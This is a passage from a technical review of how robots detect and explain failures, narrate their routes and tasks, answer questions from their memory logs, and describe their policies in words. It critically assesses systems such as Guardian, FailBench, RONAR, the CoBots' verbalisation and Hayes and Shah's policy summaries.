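One way to get examples of failure is to alter successful recordings. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) did this in a simulator by making the gripper miss its target or pick up the wrong object. They could not change what had happened in real recordings, so they sometimes changed the instructions, turning a video of a robot putting a carrot in a bowl into a failed attempt to put it on a plate. In other cases they replaced the final image with the starting one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. A larger model was given the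 reason for each failure and wrote the step-by-step reasoning that the Guardian model learned to imitate.

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) worked entirely in simulation for *FailSafe*. They pushed a robot arm off course or froze it, and kept the example if the task then failed. They also looked for movements that would bring the arm back on course, replayed the task with each correction, and kept the ones that led to success.

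In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected real failures of a two-armed robot, most of which happened while people were steering it. Annotators marked where each attempt went wrong and drew the correction on the video using a set of seven symbols. For example, a red arrow means "move forward or back", and two linked crosshairs mean that two things should line up. A language model turned these marks into written explanations, which people checked. The dataset is ViFailback, and the model trained on it is ViFailback-8B.

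| | Training data | Failures in the data | What the robot receives | Task success without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian (Pacaud and colleagues) | About 36,000 simulated and real examples, including those for testing | Five planning errors, such as steps in the wrong order, and execution errors such as a missed grasp | Written reasoning, as a hint for a new plan | 45% and 54% (ten simulated tasks) |
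| FailSafe (Lin and colleagues) | 131,000 simulated failures with corrections, and 56,000 successes | Arm in the wrong place, arm at the wrong angle, arm not moving | A corrective movement | 14.7% and 37.3% for the weakest of three robot policies, 90.7% and 98.7% for the strongest |
| ViFailback-8B (Zeng and colleagues) | 52,418 questions and answers about 4,702 real recordings | Wrong plan, gripper in the wrong position, gripper not properly open or closed, human interference | Written guidance and drawn symbols | About 51% and 74% (three real tasks) |

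The models did well in their developers' own tests. FailSafe's model named the right type of failure, or correctly reported none, in 84% of cases, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. ViFailback-8B scored 84% for explaining why an attempt failed, compared with 61% for the best general-purpose model, although a language model graded the answers by comparing each with a reference. Both tests used the same kind of recordings as the training data. Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian on three sets of real recordings that were not in its training data, and its accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%.

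Guardian also helped a real robot arm complete many more attempts. Without it, the arm completed 34 of 60 attempts under normal conditions and 9 of 60 when a person moved or swapped the objects. With Guardian checking each step and allowing up to three retries, the arm completed 44 under normal conditions and 38 with the disturbances. Pacaud and colleagues also tested the same underlying model without fine-tuning. It helped after disturbances, but under normal conditions the arm completed only 28 attempts, fewer than with no checking. The model without fine-tuning was poor at telling success from failure, and a robot that acts on false alarms can spoil work that was going well.

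### When nobody notices the failure

All these systems explain a failure only after something has detected one. If the language model in REFLECT wrongly answers that the pot is on the burner, the software moves on to the next subgoal and never looks up the sound of the pot falling. If the task later turns out to have failed, the software will look for a mistake in the plan, even though the plan was fine. If nothing detects the failure, the robot may report a success.

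The early studies give little evidence of how often this happens. Liu and colleagues tested their system only on failures, and in Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's real-robot experiments a person recorded whether the cube had stayed on. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) tests detection alone. It uses 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 of them real and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded, and three quarters of the failures happened without anyone staging or constructing them. Thirteen detectors received the instruction and the video or images, and had to answer whether the attempt had succeeded. Six were general-purpose vision-language models, two were general robotics models, and five were models fine-tuned to judge robot attempts.

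The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector recognises. Guessing or always giving the same answer scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy can be high for a detector that always gives the same answer, if that answer is right for most of the test examples. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which about 80% of the examples were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts from the same source, it recognised all 30 failures but also called 28 of the 30 successes failures.

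The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong judgment in four. An open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B-it, was close behind at 0.75. Navasardyan and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better. Scores depended more on the visual evidence a judgment required than on the robot or the type of task. Detectors did well when they could judge success by which object had moved, and badly when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On a set of precise assembly tasks, no detector scored above 0.60.

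The fine-tuned detectors did worse than the models they started from, and worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models. ViFailback-8B scored 0.59, compared with 0.68 for its starting model. It had detected failures with 98.2% accuracy on its developers' benchmark, but that benchmark contained 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" would have been right 89% of the time. Guardian scored 0.63, practically the same as its starting model. It did better than that model on the two sources its developers had produced, but averaged 0.60 against 0.64 on the other eleven. Fine-tuning seems to have taught these models to recognise the failures in their training data at the expense of others.

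Navasardyan and colleagues also report a bias towards judging attempts successful when the evidence is unclear, based on an informal reading of the reasoning Gemma generated before each answer. The reasoning often mentioned the doubtful point and then disregarded it, in one case ending with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its answer was wrong, so too little reasoning does not explain the mistakes. The evidence for the bias comes from a small share of one model's errors, and not all detectors have this bias, since RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B almost always answered "failure". Gemini 3 Flash does seem to miss many failures, as it recognised only 40% of the 30 real failures from REFLECT in the main test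 and 57% in a later run.

Cropping the images helped a little. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash pick out the part of the scene that would show the outcome and judge only that part. This raised its average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong. They didn't use sound or force measurements, though four of the sources include them. Sound made a clear difference in REFLECT, and a force sensor might reveal whether a peg is in its hole when a camera can't.

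A system that explains detected failures well can still leave many users misinformed. Suppose the delivery robot loses ten parcels, notices seven of the losses and gives the right cause for six. Its explanations would be 86% accurate if tested only on those seven. But only six of the ten people waiting for a parcel get a correct explanation, and three are told that their parcel has arrived. If the detector is instead biased towards reporting failures, the robot explains failures that never happened.

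### Causes from a list, explanations for the robot

Even after detecting a failure, a robot can usually identify only causes that its designers foresaw. The causal network is limited to the variables the experimenter listed, and FailSafe's model is limited to displacement, rotation and standstill. If the real cause is not on the list, such a system may report the nearest one instead, and a user has no easy way to tell. Lin and colleagues say their method cannot yet correct errors about objects, so it cannot correct a robot that goes for the wrong cube. The language model in REFLECT can phrase a cause freely, but the sounds and object states in its record come from fixed lists.

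Much of the recent work produces output for the robot rather than for users. Lin and colleagues criticize earlier systems for giving written explanations, because a robot cannot directly carry out a sentence such as "move left to align with the cube", which doesn't say how far to move. Their model gives the robot a movement instead. Guardian sends its reasoning to the robot's planner, and the symbols from ViFailback-8B go onto the camera image that the robot's policy receives. A person could probably read those symbols too, but none of the three projects tested whether its explanations helped users understand a failure.

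Recovery rates are only weak evidence that an explanation is right. A robot that misses a cup may pick it up on the second try even if its software identified the wrong cause. In Pacaud and colleagues' tests on the real arm, the arm alone succeeded in 43 of 120 attempts. Most of the improvement came from adding a version of Guardian that detected failures without writing out its reasoning, which raised the total to 74, compared with 82 for the full version. The full version was also somewhat better at detecting failures, so the extra eight successes may not be due to the content of its explanations.

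A correct explanation of one failure can also leave out what the user most needs to know. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty for a wet cell, *w*, is 1. The front corridor then scores 8 and the dry back corridor 10. The robot picks the lower score, so it goes through the water, skids and drops the parcel. The explanation "My wheels slipped on the wet floor" is true, but it omits that the robot chose that corridor because its objective penalizes water only lightly. An office manager might therefore blame bad luck, though the robot will make the same choice the next time the floor is wet.

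## Narrating what the robot did

People also ask about a robot's ordinary work, when nothing has gone wrong. A visitor whom the robot has just led across a building may want to know how far they walked, and an engineer may want a list of every turn. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) lists questions people might ask a robot, including "Which path did you take?", "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?" The robots are the CoBots, wheeled machines that carry objects in a basket and escort visitors at Carnegie Mellon University. They have no arms, so they ask passers-by to press the elevator buttons. By 2017 they had driven more than 1,200 kilometres, often with nobody watching. Verbalisation works well for answering the question about the path but badly for the one about lateness.

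### Turning a route into sentences

The method in *Verbalization* needs a map and a route. The map consists of points connected by straight edges. Each point has coordinates, a floor and a building, and each edge has a length and a travel time. The researchers label points with room numbers and types, such as "kitchen", and group them into corridors and bridges. A route consists of a start, a finish and the edges that connect them, with a mark wherever the robot turns.

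The simplest narrative lists every edge and turn, as in "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". This is correct, but an office worker would probably prefer room names and a researcher might want exact coordinates. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso therefore define a *verbalisation space* with three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it controls | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | 1: map coordinates; 2: angles, distances and times; 3: left turns, right turns and straight stretches; 4: rooms, corridors and other landmarks |
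| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | General picture: one statement for the whole route; summary: one for each floor; detailed narrative: one for each edge |

Each point in this space combines one level from each dimension, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 points. The software first picks the vocabulary and labels the route with it. It then cuts the route down to the part the user cares about, divides that part into segments, fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

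In the paper's worked example, a robot travels from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. For a researcher who wants landmarks, the whole route and full detail, the software merges neighbouring points that have the same label into seven segments. The narrative begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues via the elevator, a bridge, the kitchen and the 7400 corridor to office 7416.

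Suppose someone who accompanied the robot only wants to know how far they went on the seventh floor. This calls for distances and times, one floor, and the general picture. The software drops the third floor, treats the rest as one segment, and adds up the lengths and times. The result is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

Neither version would help someone whose parcel was late because the robot waited a long time for the elevator. The long one mentions the elevator but gives no times, and the short one leaves out everything before the seventh floor. A narrative that gave times around the elevator might reveal the delay, but only if they were the actual times. The software also accepts expected times, because Rosenthal and colleagues do not yet distinguish between a route the robot has driven and one it has only planned.

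The test covered the plans for 24 random routes, with all 36 combinations of settings for each. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and general-picture narratives averaged between 10 and 18. The settings therefore change the text as intended. No readers took part, so the test does not show whether the narratives answer people's questions.

### Asking for a different version

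Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues let users ask for changes in their own words, since few would want to choose levels from a table. If a user hears a detailed account of the whole route and then says "now only tell me about the open area", the software changes the locality and keeps the other two settings. If the user then asks the robot to rephrase "in terms of what you computed", the abstraction drops to level 1 and the robot gives coordinates.

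To learn which words call for which change, the researchers surveyed 100 people online, asking them to imagine that the robot had just arrived at their office. In each of twelve rounds, participants wrote a request for a certain kind of account, saw an example of the robot's answer, and then wrote a request for the opposite kind, such as a briefer one. This produced 2,400 requests. The survey's instructions determined each request's label, which was high or low on one of the three dimensions. The best classifier chose the right label out of six for 73% of the requests, compared with about 17% for guessing.

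The classifier did worse with people who were talking to the robot. Seven participants each tried to change the robot's account of four routes along all three dimensions, for 84 exchanges in total. The classifier chose the intended label in 46 (55%). One possible reason for the drop is that the survey questions contained words such as "thoroughly" and "briefer", which respondents could reuse.

Perera and colleagues report a success rate of 64%, but this includes eight exchanges in which the label was right and the user still said the new account did not match what they expected. Users judged that the new account matched in 40 of the 84 exchanges (48%) and almost matched in another 12. These errors are less serious than they would be in a single answer, because the user can rephrase and try again. The classifier picks only one label at a time, so someone who wants a shorter account of just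 the elevator may have to ask twice.

### Answers that users can check

Each of these narratives describes a single journey, but a manager may want to know about many, for example how long deliveries usually take. In *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, Perera and Veloso (2018) use the robot's log files, which developers normally keep to find bugs, as its memory. The CoBots' logs record more than 50 kinds of data, from battery voltage to the current task.

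The software translates each question into an operation on the log and a set of filters. "What was the farthest you had to travel while delivering a book?" becomes a search for the maximum distance among deliveries whose object was a book. Other operations find a minimum, an average or a total. When the software first encounters a phrase such as "farthest", it asks the user which operation the phrase means and stores the answer for next time.

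Perera and Veloso tried this on 133 questions from 20 people, starting with no stored phrases. By the end, the software made fewer than two errors in every seven questions, counting each request for help as an error. It never stopped needing help, because people kept finding new ways to ask the same thing.

A bare answer such as "42 seconds" gives the user no way to tell whether it is right. Perera and Veloso therefore propose *checkable answers*, which contain the result and enough information to verify it. When asked about its shortest task, the robot adds that it left office O713 at 1:41:01, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. The two stretches took 15 and 27 seconds, which add up to 42. For totals and averages, the robot gives the number of tasks, the longest, the shortest and either the average or the total.

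Checking can catch mistakes, including one in the paper. In its example of a total, the robot reports 14 escort tasks that took 2,163 seconds altogether, with an average of 145.50 seconds. But 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.50, so the reported average has two digits swapped. The shortest escort in the same answer is four seconds, which looks more like a cancelled task than a completed one. A user who notices this might ask for the average without it.

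The check only shows that the numbers agree. If the robot's clock was wrong, or its position estimate put it in the wrong corridor, the numbers would still agree. Perera and Veloso evaluated how well the software interprets questions, but did not study whether users check the answers.

### From corridors to kitchens

In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended verbalisation to ARMAR-III, a humanoid that picks up and puts down objects in a kitchen and so has more to narrate than a route. Its memory has three layers: the task, the planned actions that make it up, and the small movements that the sensors detect. The robot can say "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand", or describe each hand movement in millimetres.

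Their sample output shows how a narrative can mislead even when every number in the log is right. In one sentence, the robot moves its right hand from the centre of the table to a corner, "for a total of 44.345375 mm". On the robot's map, those two points are about 80 centimetres apart. The software names each end of a movement after the nearest landmark, so it describes a four-centimetre movement across the midpoint between two landmarks as a movement from one to the other.

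The log itself can also be wrong. The software records a grasp when the fingers close by more than a set amount, so it might record one when the hand closes on nothing. Zhu and colleagues would not have seen this, because they tested the system in a simulation that excluded failures.

### Narrating with a language model

Templates restrict a robot to sentences written in advance. RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, has a language model write the narrative instead. The robot, a Stretch with a mobile base and a single arm, did four household chores, including putting a dirty cup in the sink.

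The robot's sensors produce far more data than a narrative can use. RONAR first aligns the camera images, joint positions and planning data into frames 0.2 seconds apart, an average of 1,018 frames per run. To find *key events*, it then keeps a running sum of above-average movement in the camera image and in the robot's body. When the sum passes a threshold, RONAR marks a key event and resets the sum to zero. It also marks one whenever the robot starts a new step of its plan.

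For each key event, RONAR writes three summaries, one of the nearby objects and their distances, one of the state of each part of the robot, and one of the plan and the outcome of each step so far. The language model, GPT-4o, receives these summaries along with all its earlier narration so that it does not repeat itself. The user can choose alerts only, a short account without numbers, or a full account for debugging. These modes serve much the same purpose as abstraction and specificity in the CoBots' narratives.

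The selection misses many of the most important moments. At the chosen threshold, it kept about 30 frames per run, but for 38% of failures it kept no frame within 1.5 seconds. Keeping only the frames where the step changed would have left 12 frames per run and missed 43% of failures. Measuring movement therefore helped only a little, perhaps because a failed grasp can involve less movement than an ordinary drive across the room. A missed failure may still appear in a later narration if the planner detected it and recorded the step as unsuccessful.

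Experts judged how well different systems analysed 70 runs containing more than 70 failures. RONAR did about 11% better at both explaining failures and spotting risks beforehand than REFLECT, the earlier system that questions a language model about a written record. The two were about equal at finding when a failure happened. But REFLECT had to work without sound because the robot had no microphone, and sound had made a large difference in REFLECT's own tests with real recordings.

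In one study, 24 people each watched four failures, each on a different display: the video alone, the video with graphs of the sensor readings, the video with key frames, and the full RONAR display with narration. They had to say when the failure happened and, after seeing the correct time, explain it. People were most accurate with the narration, but only slightly more so than with the video alone. The clearer benefit of the narration was that it made them faster. Adding the sensor graphs to the video did not make people more accurate.

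In one failure, the robot's arm had hit a chair outside the camera's view, and most participants thought the robot could not find the sink. The narration added the details that the arm was slightly extended and the robot was turning quickly, and included a warning about an obstruction.

*I Can Tell What I am Doing* presents these results as an improvement in the efficiency of failure recovery, but they support only faster diagnosis, which is one part of recovery. Participants diagnosed recorded failures and did not have to get a robot working again. In a separate test, experts compared the system's recovery advice with a human expert's, but nobody carried out the advice. The study also covers only one robot in one home, and the paper acknowledges that generating text in two stages makes the system slow.

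Participants gave RONAR's narrations the highest rating for overall quality, 4.5 out of 5, but some of the wording goes beyond the data. One sample narration goes from "no other objects detected nearby" to "ensuring a clear path", although a detector can miss a chair. A summary of another run describes the robot as "carefully maneuvering around furniture", but the data consists of images, positions, speeds and plan steps, which don't measure how careful the robot was. A template includes such details only if its author wrote them, whereas a language model can add them itself and may invent reasons in the same way.

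### Questions about long memories

A robot that works for months accumulates too much data for a language model to read each time someone asks a question. *STaR* (2026), which treats the problem as answering questions about hour-long videos, argues that supplying the whole memory takes too much computation and that irrelevant material leads the model to make things up. Most systems therefore search the memory first. According to *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025), each memory entry in ReMEmbR, a system several recent projects use for comparison, contains the robot's position, the time and an encoded caption of what the camera saw. A language model retrieves the entries that seem relevant and answers from those.

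Researchers can mark a description as right or wrong, but for "where" and "when" questions they measure how far off the answer is. *RAVEN* (2026) also measures how much of the memory the system had to retrieve; some recordings average 3,000 frames.

What the robot stores affects all these scores. The system in *Worth Remembering* (2026) saves extra records of moments that its software classifies as surprising. Compared with DAAAM, an existing memory system, it improved accuracy on questions by 12.0% and reduced position errors by 12.4% and time errors by 15.7%, but the language model had to process 13% more text on average. These gains are relative to another system, so they do not show that the answers are reliable enough for a user to act on without checking.

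The selection could also work against some users. A corridor that is wet every morning would not surprise the robot for long, so the system might store little about it, but an office manager who has just noticed the robot's detours may want to ask about those mornings.

Retrieval errors are hard for a user to spot because the answer may describe a real event from another time. *Learning to Forget* (2026) gives examples from ARMAR-7, a later robot in the same series as the kitchen humanoid. One answer about a time was eight minutes off, and in another case the language model retrieved the wrong episode when asked about the most recent one. The robot also told a user that it had not reached the fridge, then contradicted this answer when the user asked "Why not?", because the software that searches the memory handles each question separately.

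Newer benchmarks are designed to catch answers that only sound informed. *WorldLines* (2026) scores answers that use some of the relevant facts above answers that contradict nothing but are too generic to have come from the robot's memory. *BetaMem* (2026) includes questions that the memory cannot support, which a system should decline to answer. These tests matter for everyday use because a user who asks a robot about last Tuesday usually has no other record to check the answer against.

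### What the record leaves out

Even a perfect memory would explain the robot's choices only if it included the reasons for them. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) distinguishes descriptions from explanations. "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and it becomes an explanation when the robot adds "because it was the shortest path". The CoBots' route templates have no slot for a reason. Perera and Veloso's operations can find the longest delivery but cannot identify why it took so long. In their overview of the logs, they mention the path the robot is following and whether something is blocking it, but not the routes the planner rejected.

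Recording more could fix some of this. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty for a wet cell, *w*, is 3. On a wet day, the front corridor has a total penalty of 12 and the back corridor 10. If the planner saved both totals, the narrative could include the reason the robot took the back corridor, which is that its penalty was lower. A vision-language-action model may never compare routes this way, in which case there would be no totals to save.

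More automation also brings more ways for errors to enter the record. Selvaraj points out that labelling maps by hand is impractical for large or changing buildings. She trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor a CoBot has reached, and it identified every floor correctly in the test. But if such a network mistook the sixth floor for the seventh, the robot would name the wrong rooms for the rest of the journey, with no less certainty in the wording of its narrative.

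Even a complete and correct narrative covers only the situations the robot has encountered. If the floors were dry all year, a manager who read the log would not expect the robot to take a detour on the first wet day.

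## Describing a policy in words

The office manager needs a general rule, such as "I take the back corridor when the front corridor is wet," to foresee a detour on the first wet day. A programmer could write such rules by hand, but they would go out of date with every software change, and nobody can find them by reading a neural network. Hayes and Shah generate the rules automatically from a record of what the robot does in each state, in answer to a user's question. Their procedure doesn't depend on how the controller reaches its decisions, so it works for both hand-written code and policies learned by trial and error.

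### From control code to a sentence

A programmer first marks which functions in the control code count as actions and which variables make up the state. While the robot runs, the software logs each state and the action taken there. It joins these entries into a graph of the robot's behaviour, in which the points are states and the links are the actions that lead from one state to the next.

The programmer also supplies *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests on the state, each paired with a phrase in ordinary language, such as "the front corridor is wet" or "I am carrying a parcel". The user can then ask three kinds of question.

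| Question | What the software looks up | Possible answer from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| When do you do X? | The states in which the policy chooses X | "I take the back corridor when the front corridor is wet." |
| What will you do when Y? | The states in which Y is true, and the actions chosen there | "When the front corridor is wet, I take the back corridor." |
| Why didn't you do X? | How the current state differs from the states in which the policy chooses X | "I didn't take the front corridor because it is wet." |

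The graph may contain thousands of matching states, so the software describes them by their predicates and looks for the shortest description that still separates them from all the others. Suppose C1 stands for "I am carrying a parcel" and C2 for "the front corridor is wet". The log shows the robot taking the front corridor in two kinds of state, one where C1 is true and C2 is false, and one where both are false. The full description is

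(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)

The two halves differ only in C1. Since the robot takes the front corridor whether C1 is true or false, C1 makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to

not C2

A sentence template turns this formula into "I take the front corridor when it is not wet." The software shortens longer formulas with the standard Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which repeatedly merges combinations that differ in a single predicate, then picks the smallest set of merged combinations that covers every matching state. Ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations, so most answers would be unreadable without this step.

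### What the case studies tested

One of Hayes and Shah's examples is a fault at a conveyor belt. The robot leaves a part alone, and when a person asks why, it answers that it cannot reach the part. Someone who has never seen the code now knows to check the part's position rather than the camera or the gripper. But the answer only means that a predicate was false. If the robot has misjudged the part's position, it will give the same answer about a part well within reach.

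The evaluation consists of three case studies that compare the generated descriptions with ones written by experts. The abstract mentions "facilitating fault diagnosis by non-experts", but the conveyor-belt example only illustrates how that might work. No users took part, and nobody measured whether a non-expert finds a fault sooner with the robot's answer.

In pole balancing, another of the case studies, a description can be wrong even when the log is complete. A cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and the right move depends on continuous quantities such as the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. Predicates reduce these quantities to yes or no. The description "I move right when the pole leans right" is too broad, because a good controller stops pushing right once the pole is swinging back quickly. If the programmer adds a predicate and the description becomes "I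 move right when the pole leans right and is falling further," it is too narrow, because it leaves out the moments when the pole leans right but is hardly moving and the cart still has to go right. More predicates would reduce both errors but would make the description longer.

Comparing the sentence with an expert's description is a weak check for such errors, because the expert also uses words like "leans" and may be imprecise about the same details. Counting how often the sentence gives the action the controller chose would be more informative.

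### Teams of robots

In a team, each robot needs its own copy of every predicate. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied Hayes and Shah's procedure to simulated teams and found that the answers became cluttered and left out the cooperation between robots. In their main example, a flying robot and two ground robots are on a rescue mission, and rescuing the victim takes the flying robot and one ground robot. The software's answer to when the flying robot rescues the victim was that it does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant, and the answer doesn't mention that a ground robot has to help.

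Their remedy is to have a designer specify which robots, predicates and joint actions matter for each task. The example has six predicates for each of three robots, or 18 yes-or-no variables. Keeping only the two predicates about the victim leaves six variables. This improves speed as well as clarity, because the worst-case work of minimising a formula with *n* variables grows in proportion to 3^*n* ÷ ln *n*, which is about 130 million for 18 variables and 400 for six. With four robots, the unfiltered method had not finished after an hour, while the filtered one took 31 milliseconds.

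In one study, 116 people read an explanation and then answered questions about what the robots would do on a given map. They got 5.2 of 6 questions right with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. However, the filter can hide unexpected dependences that someone looking for a fault would want to know about, and this study could not detect that drawback. If training had produced a robot that ignores victims whenever it sees a fire, the designer's list would have removed the fire from the explanation.

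Boggess and colleagues also summarise the whole mission by finding the most probable path from start to finish. They give each step a length of −log *p*, where *p* is its probability, so that the shortest path is the most probable one. A chart shows which robots complete which tasks along this path. On average, people answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same path, though they rated the two about equally on everything except completeness. Even the most probable path can be unlikely. If it has seven steps with a probability of 0.8 each, the team follows it only 21% of the time.

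The 2022 methods assume that one policy controls the whole team. Often, though, each robot has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings, and there is no shared clock to show which of two robots finished first. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the policies of such teams with a *Hasse diagram*, which shows the order of tasks only where it is known.

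Suppose robot 1 removes an obstacle, checks the stairs and helps rescue a victim. Robot 2 helps with the obstacle and then with the victim, and robot 3 fights a fire before it joins the rescue. The software goes through each robot's list of tasks. It adds a point for every new task, notes which robots took part, and draws an arrow from each task to the next one on that robot's list. It then deletes redundant arrows, such as the one from the obstacle to the victim, because the path through the stairs already implies that order. In the finished diagram, the obstacle comes before the stairs and the stairs come before the victim. The fire also comes before the victim, but no arrow connects it to the obstacle or the stairs, because its order relative to them is unknown.

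These gaps also affect the software's answers to users' questions. If a user asks when robot 1 checks the stairs, the software can answer that the obstacle must be removed first and that the fire may need to be out. The software infers "must" from what distinguished the successful cases in the simulated runs, so it could present a habit as a requirement if the robots always happened to clear the obstacle first. An answer can also consist only of "may" conditions, as in a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, where one explanation contained 153 of them.

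In a study of the summaries, 20 people correctly answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions with the new method and 3.1 with the baseline, which showed each robot's flowchart side by side. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. The baseline was at a disadvantage because each flowchart highlighted one robot's most likely sequence, and these sequences did not necessarily combine into a plan the team would follow. Participants again saw little difference in quality, rating the new summaries significantly higher only on completeness.

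Participants saw tables and lists of rules that summarized the three most frequent plans in 100 runs. Choosing the most frequent plans works when plans recur. In the largest rescue scenario, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so any plan chosen would represent only 1% of the runs.

A separate study with 21 people tested the answers to questions. The baseline ran Hayes and Shah's method on each robot and merged the results. People predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new explanations for all three types of question, and rated them higher on all seven measures of quality. Part of the advantage may come from how the test questions were worded. One sample question offered "yes", "maybe" and "no", and another asked for every task that "could occur" next. The baseline never mentions uncertain conditions, so its readers had little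 reason to choose "maybe". Both studies recruited through university mailing lists and used simulated robots on grids.

### Letting a language model choose the words

A language model can write a summary without a list of predicates. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested this on software agents that solve small grid puzzles, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. A captioning program turned what the agent saw and did into text, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised the agent's habits from the captions of 50 attempts. One habit it identified was that an agent that could see only nearby squares went straight ahead until it met an obstacle, then turned and followed the wall on its right.

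Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries. Both figures give half credit for partial matches. All the experts who judged one agent rejected the statement that it "frequently checks for walls", which the model had probably made up.

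Among 192 other participants, 75.5% preferred the text to a summary made of selected video clips. They were then shown three short videos and had to pick the agent that a summary described. The text gave no significant advantage on this task. For the short-sighted agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the clips but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent turned where it did. But the model had only a task description and a log of observations, actions and scores, so any reason it gave was a guess. Although a summary in fixed predicates is clumsy, a user can check each condition against the log. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to tell whether it matches the agent's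 behaviour.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

When a robot's decision rules are explicit, software can describe its policy from the rules as well as from a log. Many robots run on a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of checks and actions that the robot goes through from left to right at regular intervals. A "sequence" runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" also runs them in order, but stops when one succeeds.

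*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) uses the robot's behaviour tree to answer questions of the form "Why A and not B?" In one example, a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. The person makes a mistake, and the robot ends the exercise. A caregiver asks why the robot didn't show the sequence again. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

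To find this answer, the software converts the tree into a causal model, like the one that explained why a stacked cube fell. The model records whether each part of the tree ran, what it decided and whether it succeeded. Many of the connections follow from the tree's structure. For example, the second branch of a sequence runs only if the first succeeded. A designer has to supply the other connections, such as which variables each action reads or changes, and how a person's attention affects their engagement.

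The software then restores the values from the moment in question, changes one of them, and reruns the parts of the tree that depend on it. If the robot would now have done B, the change is an explanation. As with the cube, the search tries single changes before combinations. The caregiver can then ask why the frustration level was 0.8, and the software can trace the causes back through earlier runs of the tree. Because it reruns the decision code, it can also answer questions about situations the robot has never been in, which it could not do from a log alone.

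Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one variable at the start of a simulation, finding the first point at which the robot's behaviour differed, and asking why. The explanations included the changed variable in all 687 cases with randomly generated trees and all 196 with the memory exercise. This is strong evidence that the search works, but the designer's model of the person matched the rules of the simulated person. A real person's frustration will not follow those rules as closely. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result.

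Finding the right cause is less useful if the software returns many others with it. In the memory exercise, the software returned an average of nearly ten explanations for each question and as many as 37. All were valid, in that the change each one described would have led to B, but the software could not identify which one a caregiver would care about. Love and colleagues left tests with users for later.

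They also gave the same information to two language models small enough to run on a local computer. The explanations included the changed variable in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, and the smaller model often cited variables that did not exist. Larger models would probably do better, and Love and colleagues say that dividing the work into steps might help too.

Few robots are controlled entirely by one kind of program. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave a home robot a separate explainer for each skill, including a counterfactual explainer for the skill of asking people for help and a language model for navigation. If a skill has failed, the software uses that skill's explainer. Otherwise, another language model picks an explainer to suit the question. Across 180 combinations of situation and question, this system identified the true cause more often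 and made fewer false statements than a single language model given everything.

### What the descriptions leave out

A description can mention only things for which it has a predicate. The delivery robot's policy summary, for example, was wrong about a corridor with one mopped cell because "the front corridor is wet" is true whether one cell is wet or two. The programmer could add "at least two cells are wet", but would have to know beforehand that the number matters. If a learned policy reacts to glare on the floor and nobody wrote a predicate for glare, the software may use another predicate that happens to be true at the same times, such as "it is morning". Captions limit a language model's summary in the same way.

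A different error arises with states the robot never logged. Suppose the log includes wet days with the back corridor's fire door open, and dry days with it open or shut, but no wet days with it shut. The shortest rule that fits is "I take the back corridor when the front corridor is wet", which also covers wet days when the shut door blocks the back corridor. The manager cannot tell from this rule that it extrapolates to those days. Users often ask about such cases. The second-largest category of questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected was about what the robot can do, including variations on tasks it had already done.

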